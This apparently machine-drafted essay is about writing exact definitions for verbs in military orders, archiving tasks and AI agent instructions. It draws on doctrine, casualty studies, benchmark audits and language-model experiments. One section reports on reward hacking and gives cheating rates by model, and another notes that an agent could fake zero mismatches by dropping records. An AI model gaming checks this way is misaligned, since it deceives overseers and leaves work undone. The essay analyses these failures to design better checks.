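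Most of the loss looks like a failure of reasoning. A block is either on another or not, so "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" has no borderline cases. Neither does "You must visit the corridor before the pantry". The models' errors included breaking the new constraint and ignoring the ordinary rules for actions. The researchers also replaced all the names in BlocksWorld with placeholders, so that one constraint became "Do not perform action3 with object1 and object2". The problem still defined each action exactly, so vague words could not explain the errors. Yet adding constraints cut scores by two thirds or more for all four models that translated these problems into a formal language.

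Unclear wording may account for some of the rest. In one example, a red block sits on a blue block, which sits on a table beside a yellow block, and the task is to reverse the red and blue blocks. An added constraint says "You'd like to have all three blocks on the table". In ordinary English, all three are already on the table. Huang and colleagues mean that each block must touch the table, and that this goal replaces the original one. A model that reversed the two blocks but left them stacked would fail despite reading the instructions reasonably. Another constraint requires the yellow block to "move" immediately after the red one, but "move" is not one of BlocksWorld's four actions. The reader has to work out that picking a block up and putting it down counts as one move.

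The scores do not show how often this happened. The annotators were all authors on the paper, so nobody checked whether outsiders would read the sentences the same way. Huang and colleagues leave ambiguous constraints to future work. Some problems also had no solution once the constraint applied, but the prompt for direct planning asked only for a plan. Balyo and colleagues' experiment with inexpressible goals suggests that clearly explaining when to report failure would have prevented some of these errors.

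The reasoning failures are the more awkward result for a glossary, because compilers who add an exception to an entry may remove a doubt for the reviewer but give the executor another sentence to get wrong. Adding the exception as a separate step sometimes helps. When Gemini-3-Flash translated BlocksWorld problems and their constraints into PDDL together, 60 per cent of the plans were correct, compared with 74 per cent when it translated the problem first and then edited in the constraint. The other models gained less, and some did slightly worse.

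### When Unit A may leave

The relief in "until relieved" has several stages. When one unit relieves another that is holding a bypassed enemy in place, the Army expects the two to coordinate and the outgoing unit to pass on what it knows about the enemy and the terrain. If Unit A's replacements reach the bridge at noon, finish their briefing at one and take up their positions at two, any of these could count as the time of relief. The commander can settle this by writing "until the relieving commander reports having taken over".

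"Relieved" is also ambiguous. Another unit can relieve Unit A by replacing it, or a headquarters can relieve Unit A of its task and leave the bridge empty. In its paragraph on bypassing an enemy, the Army writes "until relieved by another force", which rules out the second meaning. The Bridge 4 order omits "by another force" and does not name a relieving unit, so if nobody has arranged a relief, Unit A's task may have no end.

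None of this covers the exceptions. Unit A may be about to lose its only road out, or hear that the enemy is attacking a hospital two kilometres away. Both "secure" and "until relieved" still clearly apply, as the promise did in Hart's example, but a sensible officer might leave. A purpose statement could help the officer decide. The commander could also copy the structure of the no-fire area by listing a few emergencies in which Unit A may leave without asking and requiring permission in every other case, though this depends on a working radio.

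### Archiving under a legal hold

Companies face the same problem with a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records that may be needed as evidence. Suppose 30 of the 4,212 customer records that the agent is about to archive belong to a customer who is suing the company. Under the glossary, the agent must remove the originals, but the lawyers want those 30 left where they are. The word "archive" is clear here, but in Holton's terms, a more specific rule supersedes the instruction to archive.

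The company could add "unless the record is under a legal hold" to the entry. It would then need to define which records the hold covers and when the hold ends. A hold on "everything relating to the dispute" leaves it unclear whether an invoice from before the dispute counts. A hold "until the case is over" might end when the parties settle, when the money arrives or when the time for an appeal runs out. The lawyers can remove most of these doubts by keeping a register of held records by number and removing each number themselves when the hold ends.

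The agent would then check the register and archive whatever is not on it, on McCarthy's assumption that the known obstacles are the only ones. If the lawyers learn of the lawsuit on Thursday and update the register the following Monday, the agent will archive the customer's records on Friday without breaking any of its rules. It can restore them from the archive if the copies include everything the lawyers need. It could not restore them if the hold were still missing from the register when the seven-year retention period ended and the company deleted the copies. The agent should therefore ask a person before the company deletes the copies, even when the register shows no hold.

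## Success criteria

An instruction's success criterion often depends on a matter of degree. Unit A can know which bridge to protect and when to stop, but still not know how well it has to protect it. A bridge can be more or less safe, and an enemy battalion more or less damaged, but a commander needs a yes-or-no answer about whether Unit A has secured the bridge or destroyed the battalion.

The linguists Christopher Kennedy and Beth Levin, in *Measure of Change* (2008), study verbs of gradual change such as "widen", "cool" and "dry". On their account, such a verb measures how far its object moves along a scale. If *m*(*x*, *t*) is the width of a road *x* at time *t*, then whether a crew has widened the road depends on the difference

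*d* = *m*(*x*, end) − *m*(*x*, start)

How large *d* must be depends on whether the scale has a maximum. Width has no maximum, so a crew that adds ten centimetres has widened the road, even if the road is still narrow. A shirt is as dry as it can be when no water is left, so people normally take "dry the shirt" to mean removing all the water.

Most plans need a success criterion between the two defaults of any improvement and perfection. An agent told to "speed up the website" has literally obeyed if it saves one millisecond, while an agent told to "clean the customer list" could keep looking for errors forever. The glossary compiler has to supply the intermediate criterion.

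### Safe enough for whom

Safety seems to have a maximum, since people say "completely safe" to mean there is no danger. No unit can provide complete safety in a war, and the U.S. Army's plain-language test in B-56 requires only "safe enough".

What counts as "enough" depends on how the bridge will be used. An infantry platoon can stack ammunition beside Bridge 4 while shells land half a kilometre away, but a helicopter squadron could hardly refuel there. The bridge could therefore be safe enough for the platoon but not for the squadron on the same afternoon, and the order to Unit A does not specify who will use it.

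The Army's ban on observed fire is stricter than the wording it introduces with "Stated simply", though that phrase implies the two are equivalent. Suppose that over three weeks one observed mortar round lands on Bridge 4, chips the parapet and stops traffic for ten minutes. Unit A would fail under the ban, yet almost anyone would call the bridge safe enough.

"Prevent" also leaves unclear whether to judge a unit by the result or by its readiness. If no enemy comes near Bridge 4 all month, the bridge will be intact even if Unit A slept through its watches. A commander who judges by the result would say the unit had secured the bridge. Judging by readiness means asking whether the unit could have stopped an attack, which requires specifying how large an attack. The two methods also give different verdicts on a well-prepared company that loses the bridge to a whole enemy division. The Army's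 wording favours judging by the result, which makes the verdict depend partly on luck.

### How much damage destroys a battalion

Paragraph B-23 has two standards for "destroy". A unit destroys a combat system, such as a tank, by damaging it so badly that it cannot perform any function and cannot be made usable again without being entirely rebuilt. This standard requires close to the maximum possible damage and leaves few doubtful cases, although a tank with a burnt-out engine and a working radio can still perform one function.

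A unit destroys an enemy force by physically making it "combat-ineffective until it is reconstituted". The Army does not specify how much damage this takes, and writes that it depends on the enemy unit's type, discipline and morale. That is probably true, but an artillery officer ten kilometres away has to decide when to stop firing without being able to see the enemy's morale.

The neighbouring verbs do not help much, because the Army separates them mainly by how the enemy recovers. A suppressed enemy becomes effective again once the firing stops or moves to another target. A neutralized enemy may eventually recover through repairs, as with the radar, or by replacing its casualties. A destroyed enemy needs reconstitution. Nobody can observe the recovery until later, and the categories overlap. If an enemy battalion returns to the fight after taking in 200 replacements, it has replaced its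 casualties, which suggests that it was only neutralized. But 200 replacements might also amount to reconstitution, which would mean the attack had destroyed it.

A unit can become ineffective without casualties. Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, describes a British Army exercise in which soldiers who got no sleep were militarily ineffective after three days. Guns that kept an enemy battalion awake for three nights might have the same effect. In July 1944 a German colonel in Normandy hid an exhausted parachute regiment from both sides and let the men sleep for 24 hours. The regiment then went on fighting very well. It is unclear whether the Americans had "physically" made the regiment ineffective, or whether a day's sleep counts as reconstituting it.

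For decades, American fire-support doctrine avoided such questions by using percentages. An enemy unit counted as suppressed after losing 3 per cent of its people or equipment, neutralized after losing 10 per cent, and destroyed after losing 30 per cent. A battalion of 600 therefore counted as destroyed at 180 casualties but not at 179. Nobody seems to know where the figures came from, but they let planners work out how many shells to order and tell gunners when to stop.

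### Clark's battalions

In 1954 Dorothy Clark of the Operations Research Office, a research centre run by Johns Hopkins University, tested whether infantry battalions stop being effective at a particular casualty level. According to Wainstein, Clark had data on 44 American battalions in seven engagements in Europe during the Second World War. Clark looked for three kinds of "break", in which a battalion stopped its attack to reorganise and then resumed it, switched from attack to defence, or gave up its defence and withdrew.

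Casualties at the break averaged about 40 per cent, but ranged from about 1 per cent to nearly 100 across battalions. Clark called the idea of a fixed percentage "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data". She listed eleven other factors that might matter, including the weather and other stresses, the importance of the mission, and the strength of the opposition. She thought the most frequent and powerful were failures of leadership, of communications, and of fire support and reinforcement.

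*Decision in Battle* (Helmbold 1971) reprints casualty figures for 30 of Clark's failed or interrupted attacks. The figures cover each battalion's casualties on the day of the break and the two days before it, and range from 3 to 33 per cent. Possible thresholds are easy to try out on them.

| Threshold | Attacks that stopped before reaching it | Attacks that continued past it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 20 |
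| 20 per cent | 23 | 7 |
| 30 per cent | 26 | 4 |

An umpire who used the 20 per cent rule would have treated 23 battalions as still able to attack when they had stopped, and would have halted the other seven too early. A different threshold would change the mix of mistakes but not eliminate them.

Clark's evidence has weaknesses too. In the Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018), Christopher Lawrence argues that the 43 cases he counts are far too few for so many variables, and notes that one of the three categories contained only nine. The cases also come from battalions that broke, so they cannot show how many others took the same losses and carried on. A break is not quite the same as ineffectiveness, since some of these battalions resumed their attacks. In the Dupuy Institute's *The 40% Rule* (2024), Lawrence doubts that anyone has ever properly studied when a unit becomes ineffective.

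The published figures also seem to conflict. Lawrence counts 15 battalions that had lost more than 40 per cent before they broke, while none of the 30 attacks Helmbold lists has losses above 33 per cent. If those 30 are among Lawrence's 43, at least two of them must have losses above 40 per cent in Lawrence's count and 33 per cent or less in Helmbold's. The figures most likely differ because Helmbold's cover only three days. A casualty threshold therefore needs a stated period, just as a threshold for tree cover needs a stated area.

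It also needs a total to divide by. Wainstein notes that 93 per cent of the Union Army in the American Civil War had combat jobs, compared with under 30 per cent of the American forces of the 1980s. At Antietam in 1862, both armies lost about a third of their men in one day and could still fight. A modern army that lost a third of its people, mostly at the front, would have few left to fight.

Wainstein also reviewed 54 actions from the First World War to the Falklands. In 11, a formation collapsed, surrendered, stalled or had to leave the line, with losses from almost nothing to 56 per cent. In the other 43, the formation kept attacking or defending, often after very heavy losses. At Neuve Chapelle in 1915, the Second Scottish Rifles attacked with 700 men and lost 469 in a day, more than twice the 30 per cent loss at which the rule counts a unit as destroyed. The next evening a second lieutenant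 got the survivors into position to attack again, but their superiors cancelled the attack.

Wainstein picked actions for which figures were available and describes the survey as impressionistic, so 43 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often units fight on. But one case like the Scottish Rifles is enough to refute a fixed rule. Wainstein's own standard is that nobody can call a formation ineffective while some of its men continue to fight "as an organized entity". This avoids percentages, but it reintroduces "organized", the word that made it hard to tell when a village was clear.

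Instead of a single threshold, Helmbold considered a curve *F*(*u*), the probability that a force gives up by the time it has lost a fraction *u* of its strength. A fixed threshold is the special case in which *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at one point. Helmbold found that even the general rule conflicted with the historical data in several essential respects. One possible reason is that commanders watch the enemy's losses as well as their own. The data are also rough, because reported casualties can include people killed after their side had already broken.

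The percentages stayed in use despite all this. The Army's 1964 manual for umpires on exercises included charts showing a defending battalion as almost certain to break at about 40 per cent casualties and an attacking one as almost certain to halt at about 20. Many combat models then applied a threshold of 30 or 40 per cent to units of any size. According to the Dupuy Institute, only two of the 91 American divisions that fought in the Second World War ever lost more than 30 per cent in a week, yet many had to change posture after much smaller losses. A model with that threshold would have kept nearly all of them in the attack.

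Umpires and programmers presumably kept the numbers because they need an answer for every unit, and they can't get one from "it depends on morale". A percentage settles every case, but sometimes wrongly. How much the errors matter depends on the job. A rough average may be good enough for ordering a month's ammunition, but not for telling a company that it can safely move past the Scottish Rifles.

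### Mission success in twenty seconds

Military planning systems that use AI have done the same. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents write plans for an air attack and a simulator tests them. Bombers and fighters must get through air defences to a command centre. The main measure is the mission success rate, the share of simulated runs in which the plan destroys the command centre. Each run ends when the command centre or the whole attacking force is gone, or after 20 seconds of simulated time.

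Inside the simulator, "destroy" has no borderline cases because a program tracks every unit's health. The time limit still produces odd verdicts. A plan that would destroy the command centre in the twenty-first second fails, while one that destroys it in the nineteenth second but loses every bomber succeeds.

The researchers deal with losses by scoring them separately. They combine three measures into a plan quality score:

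*PQS* = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

The cost covers lost aircraft and used ammunition, and the deviation is how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. The three weights (λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃) determine how many aircraft a command centre is worth. Someone has to choose the weights, and a better definition of "destroy" would not make that choice easier.

The weights can matter a lot. The researchers report success rates for seven example plans and rank seven plans by simulated performance. If both lists use the same numbering, Plan 7 had the highest success rate against the strongest opponent, at 73.3 per cent, but ranked last because it flew into concentrated fire, while Plan 6 ranked first with a success rate of 60 per cent.

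A success rate also depends on the defender. The researchers ran the same plans against a simple opponent called No_Brain, the language model GLM-5, and their own opponent, ACSE, which predicts where the attackers will fly. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Plans written by | Scenario | No_Brain | GLM-5 | ACSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 58.67 | 100.00 | 48.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 54.67 | 73.33 | 50.67 |
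| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53.33 | 53.33 | 44.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65.33 | 100.00 | 53.33 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 6.67 | 66.67 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4.00 | 33.33 | 1.33 |

A reviewer who reads that a set of plans "succeeds 100 per cent of the time" needs to know that the same plans succeed 48 per cent of the time against a better defender. The system's headline result also depends on the opponent. Huang and colleagues report that the system improves mission success by 19.4 per cent over a single language model, which is a rise from 72 to 86 per cent against No_Brain. Against ACSE, its plans succeeded 61 per cent of the time. That was still the best result of any planner they tested, so the ranking seems to depend less on the opponent than the percentages do.

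### "Fix" as a list of tests

Programmers have given "fix" an equally exact definition. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 public Python projects. An AI system receives the report and the project's code and has to write a change that solves the problem. A program then runs tests from the project, including those its developers added with their own solution, which the AI system does not see. The change counts as a fix if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

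Two graders who run the same tests should always agree, which is unlikely for two programmers who judge the change by reading it. But the tests are based on one solution and can reject others that work just as well.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might unfairly reject a valid solution, and 38.3 per cent for problem reports that did not specify clearly enough what a solution had to do. OpenAI discarded about two thirds of the 1,699 and published 500 of those that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

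Even these 500 tasks had faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so an AI system that solves the problem but names its function differently will fail. Faults are probably rarer among the tasks outside the audit, since the model had less trouble with those. But the defective tasks already found, about 82, make up 16 per cent of the full set, which developers had previously checked for this kind of fault.

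Tests can also be too lenient. If users report that a program crashes on dates before 1970, and the tests cover only 31 December 1969, a change that fixes only that day will pass.

### Passing without doing the job

An AI agent may well exploit a weakness in a success criterion to score well without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Enemy battalions assessed under the 30 per cent rule do not adapt to the criterion in this way. Reward hacking differs from vagueness because the agent clearly meets the written criterion but clearly has not done what anyone wanted.

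NIST, the US standards agency, describes a form of cheating called "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task using information it would not have in a realistic setting. NIST gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Its staff checked each case of successful cheating they report, but warn that their method may have missed others.

In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing comparative figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

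The best rates are low, but agents get many chances to cheat each day, and Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for very close to zero. If ordinary work were as tempting as the scenarios, an agent that met ten such chances a day would cheat about twice in a working week at a rate of 4.1 per cent, and about once every two and a half weeks at 0.8 per cent.

CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11 per cent for the best model (Claude Opus 5.5), 39 per cent for the runner-up (Muse Spark 1.3), and 75 to 78 per cent for models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families. The two projects use different tasks and their own definitions of cheating, so neither project's figures give the chance that an agent will cheat on a company's own work. Both show very large differences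 between models.

Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep an agent from cheating. This instruction is vague, because it doesn't settle borderline cases such as copying five lines from a manual. But it covers shortcuts that the test writers never thought of, which an exact list of forbidden shortcuts would miss.

### Testing the bridge and the archive

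The commander could give Unit A a checklist for Bridge 4. Anti-tank weapons must cover both approaches, a patrol must have searched all ground within mortar range in the past 12 hours, and enemy fire must not have hit the bridge in the past 24 hours. An inspector could check nearly all of this before a convoy sets out, without judging what "safe enough" means.

The checklist can still be wrong. It would miss an enemy battery that is holding its fire until the trucks arrive, and one stray bullet in the twenty-third hour would delay a convoy that could have crossed safely. The commander can limit the damage by using the list only to decide when Unit A may report the bridge ready. Unit A would still have a duty under B-56 to prevent the enemy from damaging the bridge, so it could not ignore a battery it had spotted, even if every item on the list was met.

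The word "matches" is vague in the company's entry for "archive". The company could require each copy to be identical to the original, character for character. That rule would reject a good copy in which the archive has stored 3/4/2015 as 2015-04-03. It would also accept a copy whose link to a signed contract still points to the live database, where the agent is about to remove the contract.

"Remove" needs a standard too. Many databases at first only mark a deleted record as deleted. Users no longer see it, but it stays on the disk for a while and is also in last night's backup. Hiding the record is enough if the company wants shorter customer lists, but not if a former customer has demanded that the company erase the data.

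An agent that must report zero mismatches could do so by quietly dropping awkward records before it compares anything. The company should therefore have a separate program compare the archive with the approved list of 4,212 records, and have an employee open some of the copies. If 42 of the copies are faulty, a check of 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, while a check of 300 has about a 96 per cent chance. The employee should do this before the agent removes the originals, because a faulty copy is easy to replace while the original still exists.

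## Do people and models apply a fixed definition alike?

A reviewer and an executor can judge the same order differently because one of them does not know the official definition, or because both know it but apply it differently. A copy of the glossary solves the first problem, but two officers who have both studied paragraph B-56 can still disagree about an unobserved shell. Few experiments separate these causes, and there is especially little evidence on military verbs.

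### What trainers see in officers' orders

MSTP's trainers have observed "seize" turning into "secure" on the way down the chain of command. They write that they "often" see staffs use terms loosely, but they give no count of orders, so the problem could affect one order in five or one in a hundred.

The trainers also see staffs misuse "screen", "guard" and "cover", which are three ways to protect a main force. A screening unit watches and reports, and fights only to protect itself. A guarding unit fights to gain time for the main force. A covering unit operates apart from the main force and engages the enemy before they can attack it. A division that writes "screen" where its superior wrote "guard" has dropped the duty to fight for the main force.

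Nobody who had just read the entries would call this a borderline case. Such mistakes seem to come from ignorance or haste, and a program could find many of them by comparing the verbs in the two orders. It would also raise false alarms, since a division may have good reason to secure one hill as its part in a larger seizure. Lawrence Shattuck's study of battalion orders measured agreement on what commanders intended, not on what their verbs meant.

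### Annotators and close senses

Linguists have better figures, because they employ annotators to label which sense of a word each sentence uses. Two annotators label the same sentences separately, and the agreement rate is the share of sentences they label the same way. The annotators have the definitions in front of them, so few disagreements come from not knowing the definitions.

Agreement depends heavily on how finely a dictionary divides a word's senses. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, has eight senses for the verb "control", including having power over something, influencing someone skilfully and lessening something's intensity. The OntoNotes project, which labelled over a million words of English text, merged the eight into two. One is roughly to exercise power over something or hold it within limits, and the other is to check something against a standard.

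In *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006), a linguist groups the WordNet senses of a verb, and two people label 50 sentences with the groups. If they agree on less than 90 per cent, the linguist revises the groups and they try again. "Drive" has 22 senses in WordNet. One of the resulting groups includes "He drives a taxi" and "drive to school". Another, for forcing something into a position, includes "drive a nail" and "drive back the invaders".

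In *Number or Nuance*, Brown, Rood and Palmer compared WordNet's verb senses with OntoNotes' merged senses on the same sentences, about 70 for each of 40 verbs. Annotators agreed 91 per cent of the time with the merged senses and 56 per cent with WordNet's. The verbs averaged 14.6 senses in WordNet and 6.2 in OntoNotes, so the researchers tested whether the longer lists caused the difference. They gave some annotators only the WordNet senses that belonged to a single merged group, 5.6 on average. These annotators agreed 53 per cent of the time, no better than the 59 per cent that others reached on the same sentences with the full list. The closeness of the senses, rather than their number, caused the disagreement.

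The 91 per cent figure somewhat overstates how consistently people apply a fixed definition. OntoNotes revised its sense groups until annotators agreed on them, although it stopped after the third version whatever the result. About half the sentences also used the verb's most common merged sense, which makes some agreement easy. Merged senses also carry less information. Cinková, Holub and Kríž (2012), in *Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging*, note that agreement and fineness are both tied to how much information the senses give. For example, two annotators who pick the first merged sense of "control" agree, but their label does not distinguish ruling a province from moderating one's temper.

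Glossary compilers face the same trade-off between fine distinctions and agreement. "Secure", "control" and "retain" are arguably as close in meaning as many WordNet senses, so officers choosing among them may often disagree even with the manual open. If the Army merged all three into "protect", agreement would probably rise, but a commander could no longer use the verb to indicate whether enemy patrols may cross the bridge.

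The OntoNotes figures are mainly about ambiguity. An annotator decides which sense a writer used, not whether a doubtful case falls under it. Two annotators can agree that "clear the village" means removing the enemy without deciding whether the village is clear if a straggler remains in a cellar. Annotators can also agree and both be wrong. To address this problem, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in a later paper also titled *OntoNotes*, used software to pick out suspicious sentences on which the annotators had agreed.

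### Aircraft mechanics and Simplified English

Many aircraft mechanics read English as a foreign language, so the aerospace industry developed a restricted form of English for its manuals, now called Simplified Technical English. Macmillan's *Understanding Simplified English for Nonnative Speakers* describes such languages as a basic set of grammar rules and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with one meaning each. For example, "right" is the opposite of "left" and never means "correct", so the answer "Right" to "Do I turn left?" could only mean "turn right".

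Trials have had mixed results. In *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996) tested 175 practising technicians on 16 workcards, the sheets that tell a mechanic what to do. Technicians who read Simplified English scored significantly better on a comprehension test, especially on difficult cards and among non-native speakers. A new page layout made no difference.

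Two studies of non-native speakers found smaller effects. Eckert (1997), in *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors from Mexican aviation schools. They understood Simplified English better overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Stewart, in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, found a similar result among 41 technical students from 21 countries. Weaker readers in that group seemed to benefit more.

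A comprehension test does not show whether a mechanic will do the job correctly. *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (2002) reports an experiment in which experienced and inexperienced people worked on a small engine with the original instructions, a version in Simplified English or a hybrid. They made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original, but more with the hybrid. This should worry anyone who defines a plan's verbs and leaves the rest in free English, although such a plan may differ from the hybrid in other ways.

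*To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five trials from the 1990s. Only two found a significant general benefit, and in both the benefit came from the difficult cards. None found that Simplified English saved time. The review also lists a 1996 thesis by Chervak, on how well people performed a maintenance procedure, among the trials without a significant result. If the thesis and the 2002 article describe the same experiment, their reported outcomes conflict.

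The largest study surveyed 941 maintenance staff in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States, according to *Simplifying the Technicalities* (Werfelman, 2007). Its results are among the least encouraging. Ma, Drury and Marin report that language errors were fairly common, but that staff caught most of them before they did any damage. The researchers tried Simplified English, translation, an English-speaking coach and a glossary in the local language, and recommended only translation and language training as effective. Simplified English may not help much if a mechanic has trouble reading English at all.

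Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, tested 254 staff in Chinese-speaking countries, who tended to keep their accuracy constant and vary their speed. If a reader slows down over an unclear sentence until it makes sense, an accuracy score will not show the difficulty. But the trials in Jahchan and colleagues' review found no gain in speed either.

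These results don't isolate the effect of allowing only one meaning per word, because Simplified English also restricts grammar. The tests also had correct answers, so they could show whether a mechanic misunderstood a card, but little about whether two mechanics who understood it would judge a worn bolt differently.

Tests on experts can miss unclear wording. Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, tested ten writing rules on 55 French nuclear engineers and 34 other people. The participants read nuclear instructions and cooking instructions with the same grammar, while keeping a three-digit number in mind. Avoiding negatives, writing quantities as numerals and using the form "X or more" helped everyone. Limiting sentences to 25 words did not help. Marking conditions with "if" and "otherwise"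 helped with the cooking instructions, but it did not help the engineers with the nuclear ones, because they already knew what the procedure had to mean. A glossary that works well among experienced officers may therefore still fail with a recruit or a software agent.

### Five models judge 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* measures how much language models agree when they read the same rule. The researchers took 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models and turned them into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies complied with the rules, using real conversations from the WildChat collection. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the researchers used a set of 5,000 for their main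 tests.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the figure was above 85 per cent. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Every judge had the full text of the rule but no definition of "clearly recognize", and most chatbot conversations have little to do with equality. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, a judge has to decide whether a reply that never mentions equality breaks the rule.

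The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. With yes-or-no verdicts, *H* is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives about 0.72.

The researchers first gave the judges methods for interpreting the rules. One of the 12 methods keeps to the literal text, another looks to the rule's purpose, and the rest come from narrower principles that courts use to interpret statutes. The researchers tested the methods on the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement on all five was at or near its highest without a method. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Many of the methods improved agreement on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

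Without a method for interpreting rules, the models leaned towards broad readings on average, but to different degrees, and most preferred a narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and other harms. A glossary that doesn't specify how to read its entries leaves each model to choose between broad and narrow readings.

Rewriting the rules had a large effect. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement. They tried this on five other rules and tested the results on conversations they had not used for the rewriting.

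| What the original rule required | Entropy before | Entropy after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 | 90% |
| Respect privacy, family, property and other rights | 0.345 | 0.096 | 72% |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 | 84% |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 | 92% |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 | 95% |

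A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, made all the judgments in this test. It judged each conversation 12 times, using a different method of reading each time. Entropy would be 0.413 if one judgment differed from the other 11 in every conversation, and 0.033 if this happened in only about 8 per cent of conversations and the rest were unanimous. The reductions are large, but they don't show that five different models would agree as well on the new wording. The table also can't be compared directly with the results for prescribed methods, which come from different rules and judges.

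The rewriting turned the first three rules from duties into prohibitions. For example, "must respect everyone's privacy" became "must not infringe upon anyone's privacy". Readers can disagree about whether a pancake recipe respects privacy, but it clearly does not infringe it. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about how to apply a rule that has nothing to do with the conversation, and the rewriting may have worked largely by settling that. If so, it resolved underspecification, and doubtful cases of "infringe" would remain.

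A prohibition also requires less than a positive instruction. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A reply that describes torture neutrally might break the old rule but satisfy the new one. The researchers mention this kind of shift but reverse the two versions in their discussion. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning.

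The researchers accept that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. A rule that every response satisfies would reduce the entropy to zero but would be useless.

### Familiar words with official meanings

The Army gives special meanings to the everyday words "secure", "clear" and "fix". A model can get such a word wrong because it was never given the definition, or because it did not follow the definition it was given. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested these possibilities separately in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*.

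The researchers began with 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a familiar word or symbol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. The best current models therefore rarely ignore a definition given in the question, at least when the question is short.

Wu and Xiao then invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked about the words without giving their definitions. The figures are percentages of wrong answers.

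| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words, which are at least recognizable as words to look up. This is a reason to give glossary verbs an unusual form, such as "SECURE-A", so that readers can see they have an entry. However, people might dislike reading such plans, and the models still got many invented words wrong.

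DeepSeek answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly without the definitions, 97 per cent with them, and 71 per cent when it wrote its own definitions from general knowledge. Asking an agent to explain what it takes "secure" to mean is therefore no substitute for giving it the Army's entry, though the explanation could reveal a misunderstanding to a reviewer.

Real contracts were harder. In one, "Trademarks" meant only the names in an exhibit at the back. When asked whether a distributor had to report a similar name that was not in the exhibit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Across 1,500 such questions, the definitions corrected 163 of the model's 320 errors but caused 83 new ones, so its accuracy rose only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent.

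Ignorance may explain about half of the original errors. Vagueness does not explain all the rest, because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model did not have. Some answers marked as errors may be correct, since a model also drafted the answer key. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both supported the key's answer in only 13.

An agent may also fail to find the definition. In Wu and Xiao's tests, a search of the contracts returned the relevant definition in only 29 to 44 per cent of cases. Software that sends an order to an agent should therefore attach the glossary entries for the verbs in the order, so that the agent does not have to search a long manual.

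### How firmly a definition holds

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer" might mean "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75 per cent of their translations overall, 86 per cent when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64 per cent when it suited the old one. They used it less often for common words than for rarer ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 25 per cent for an older DeepSeek model to 98 per cent for the larger of two Gemma models.

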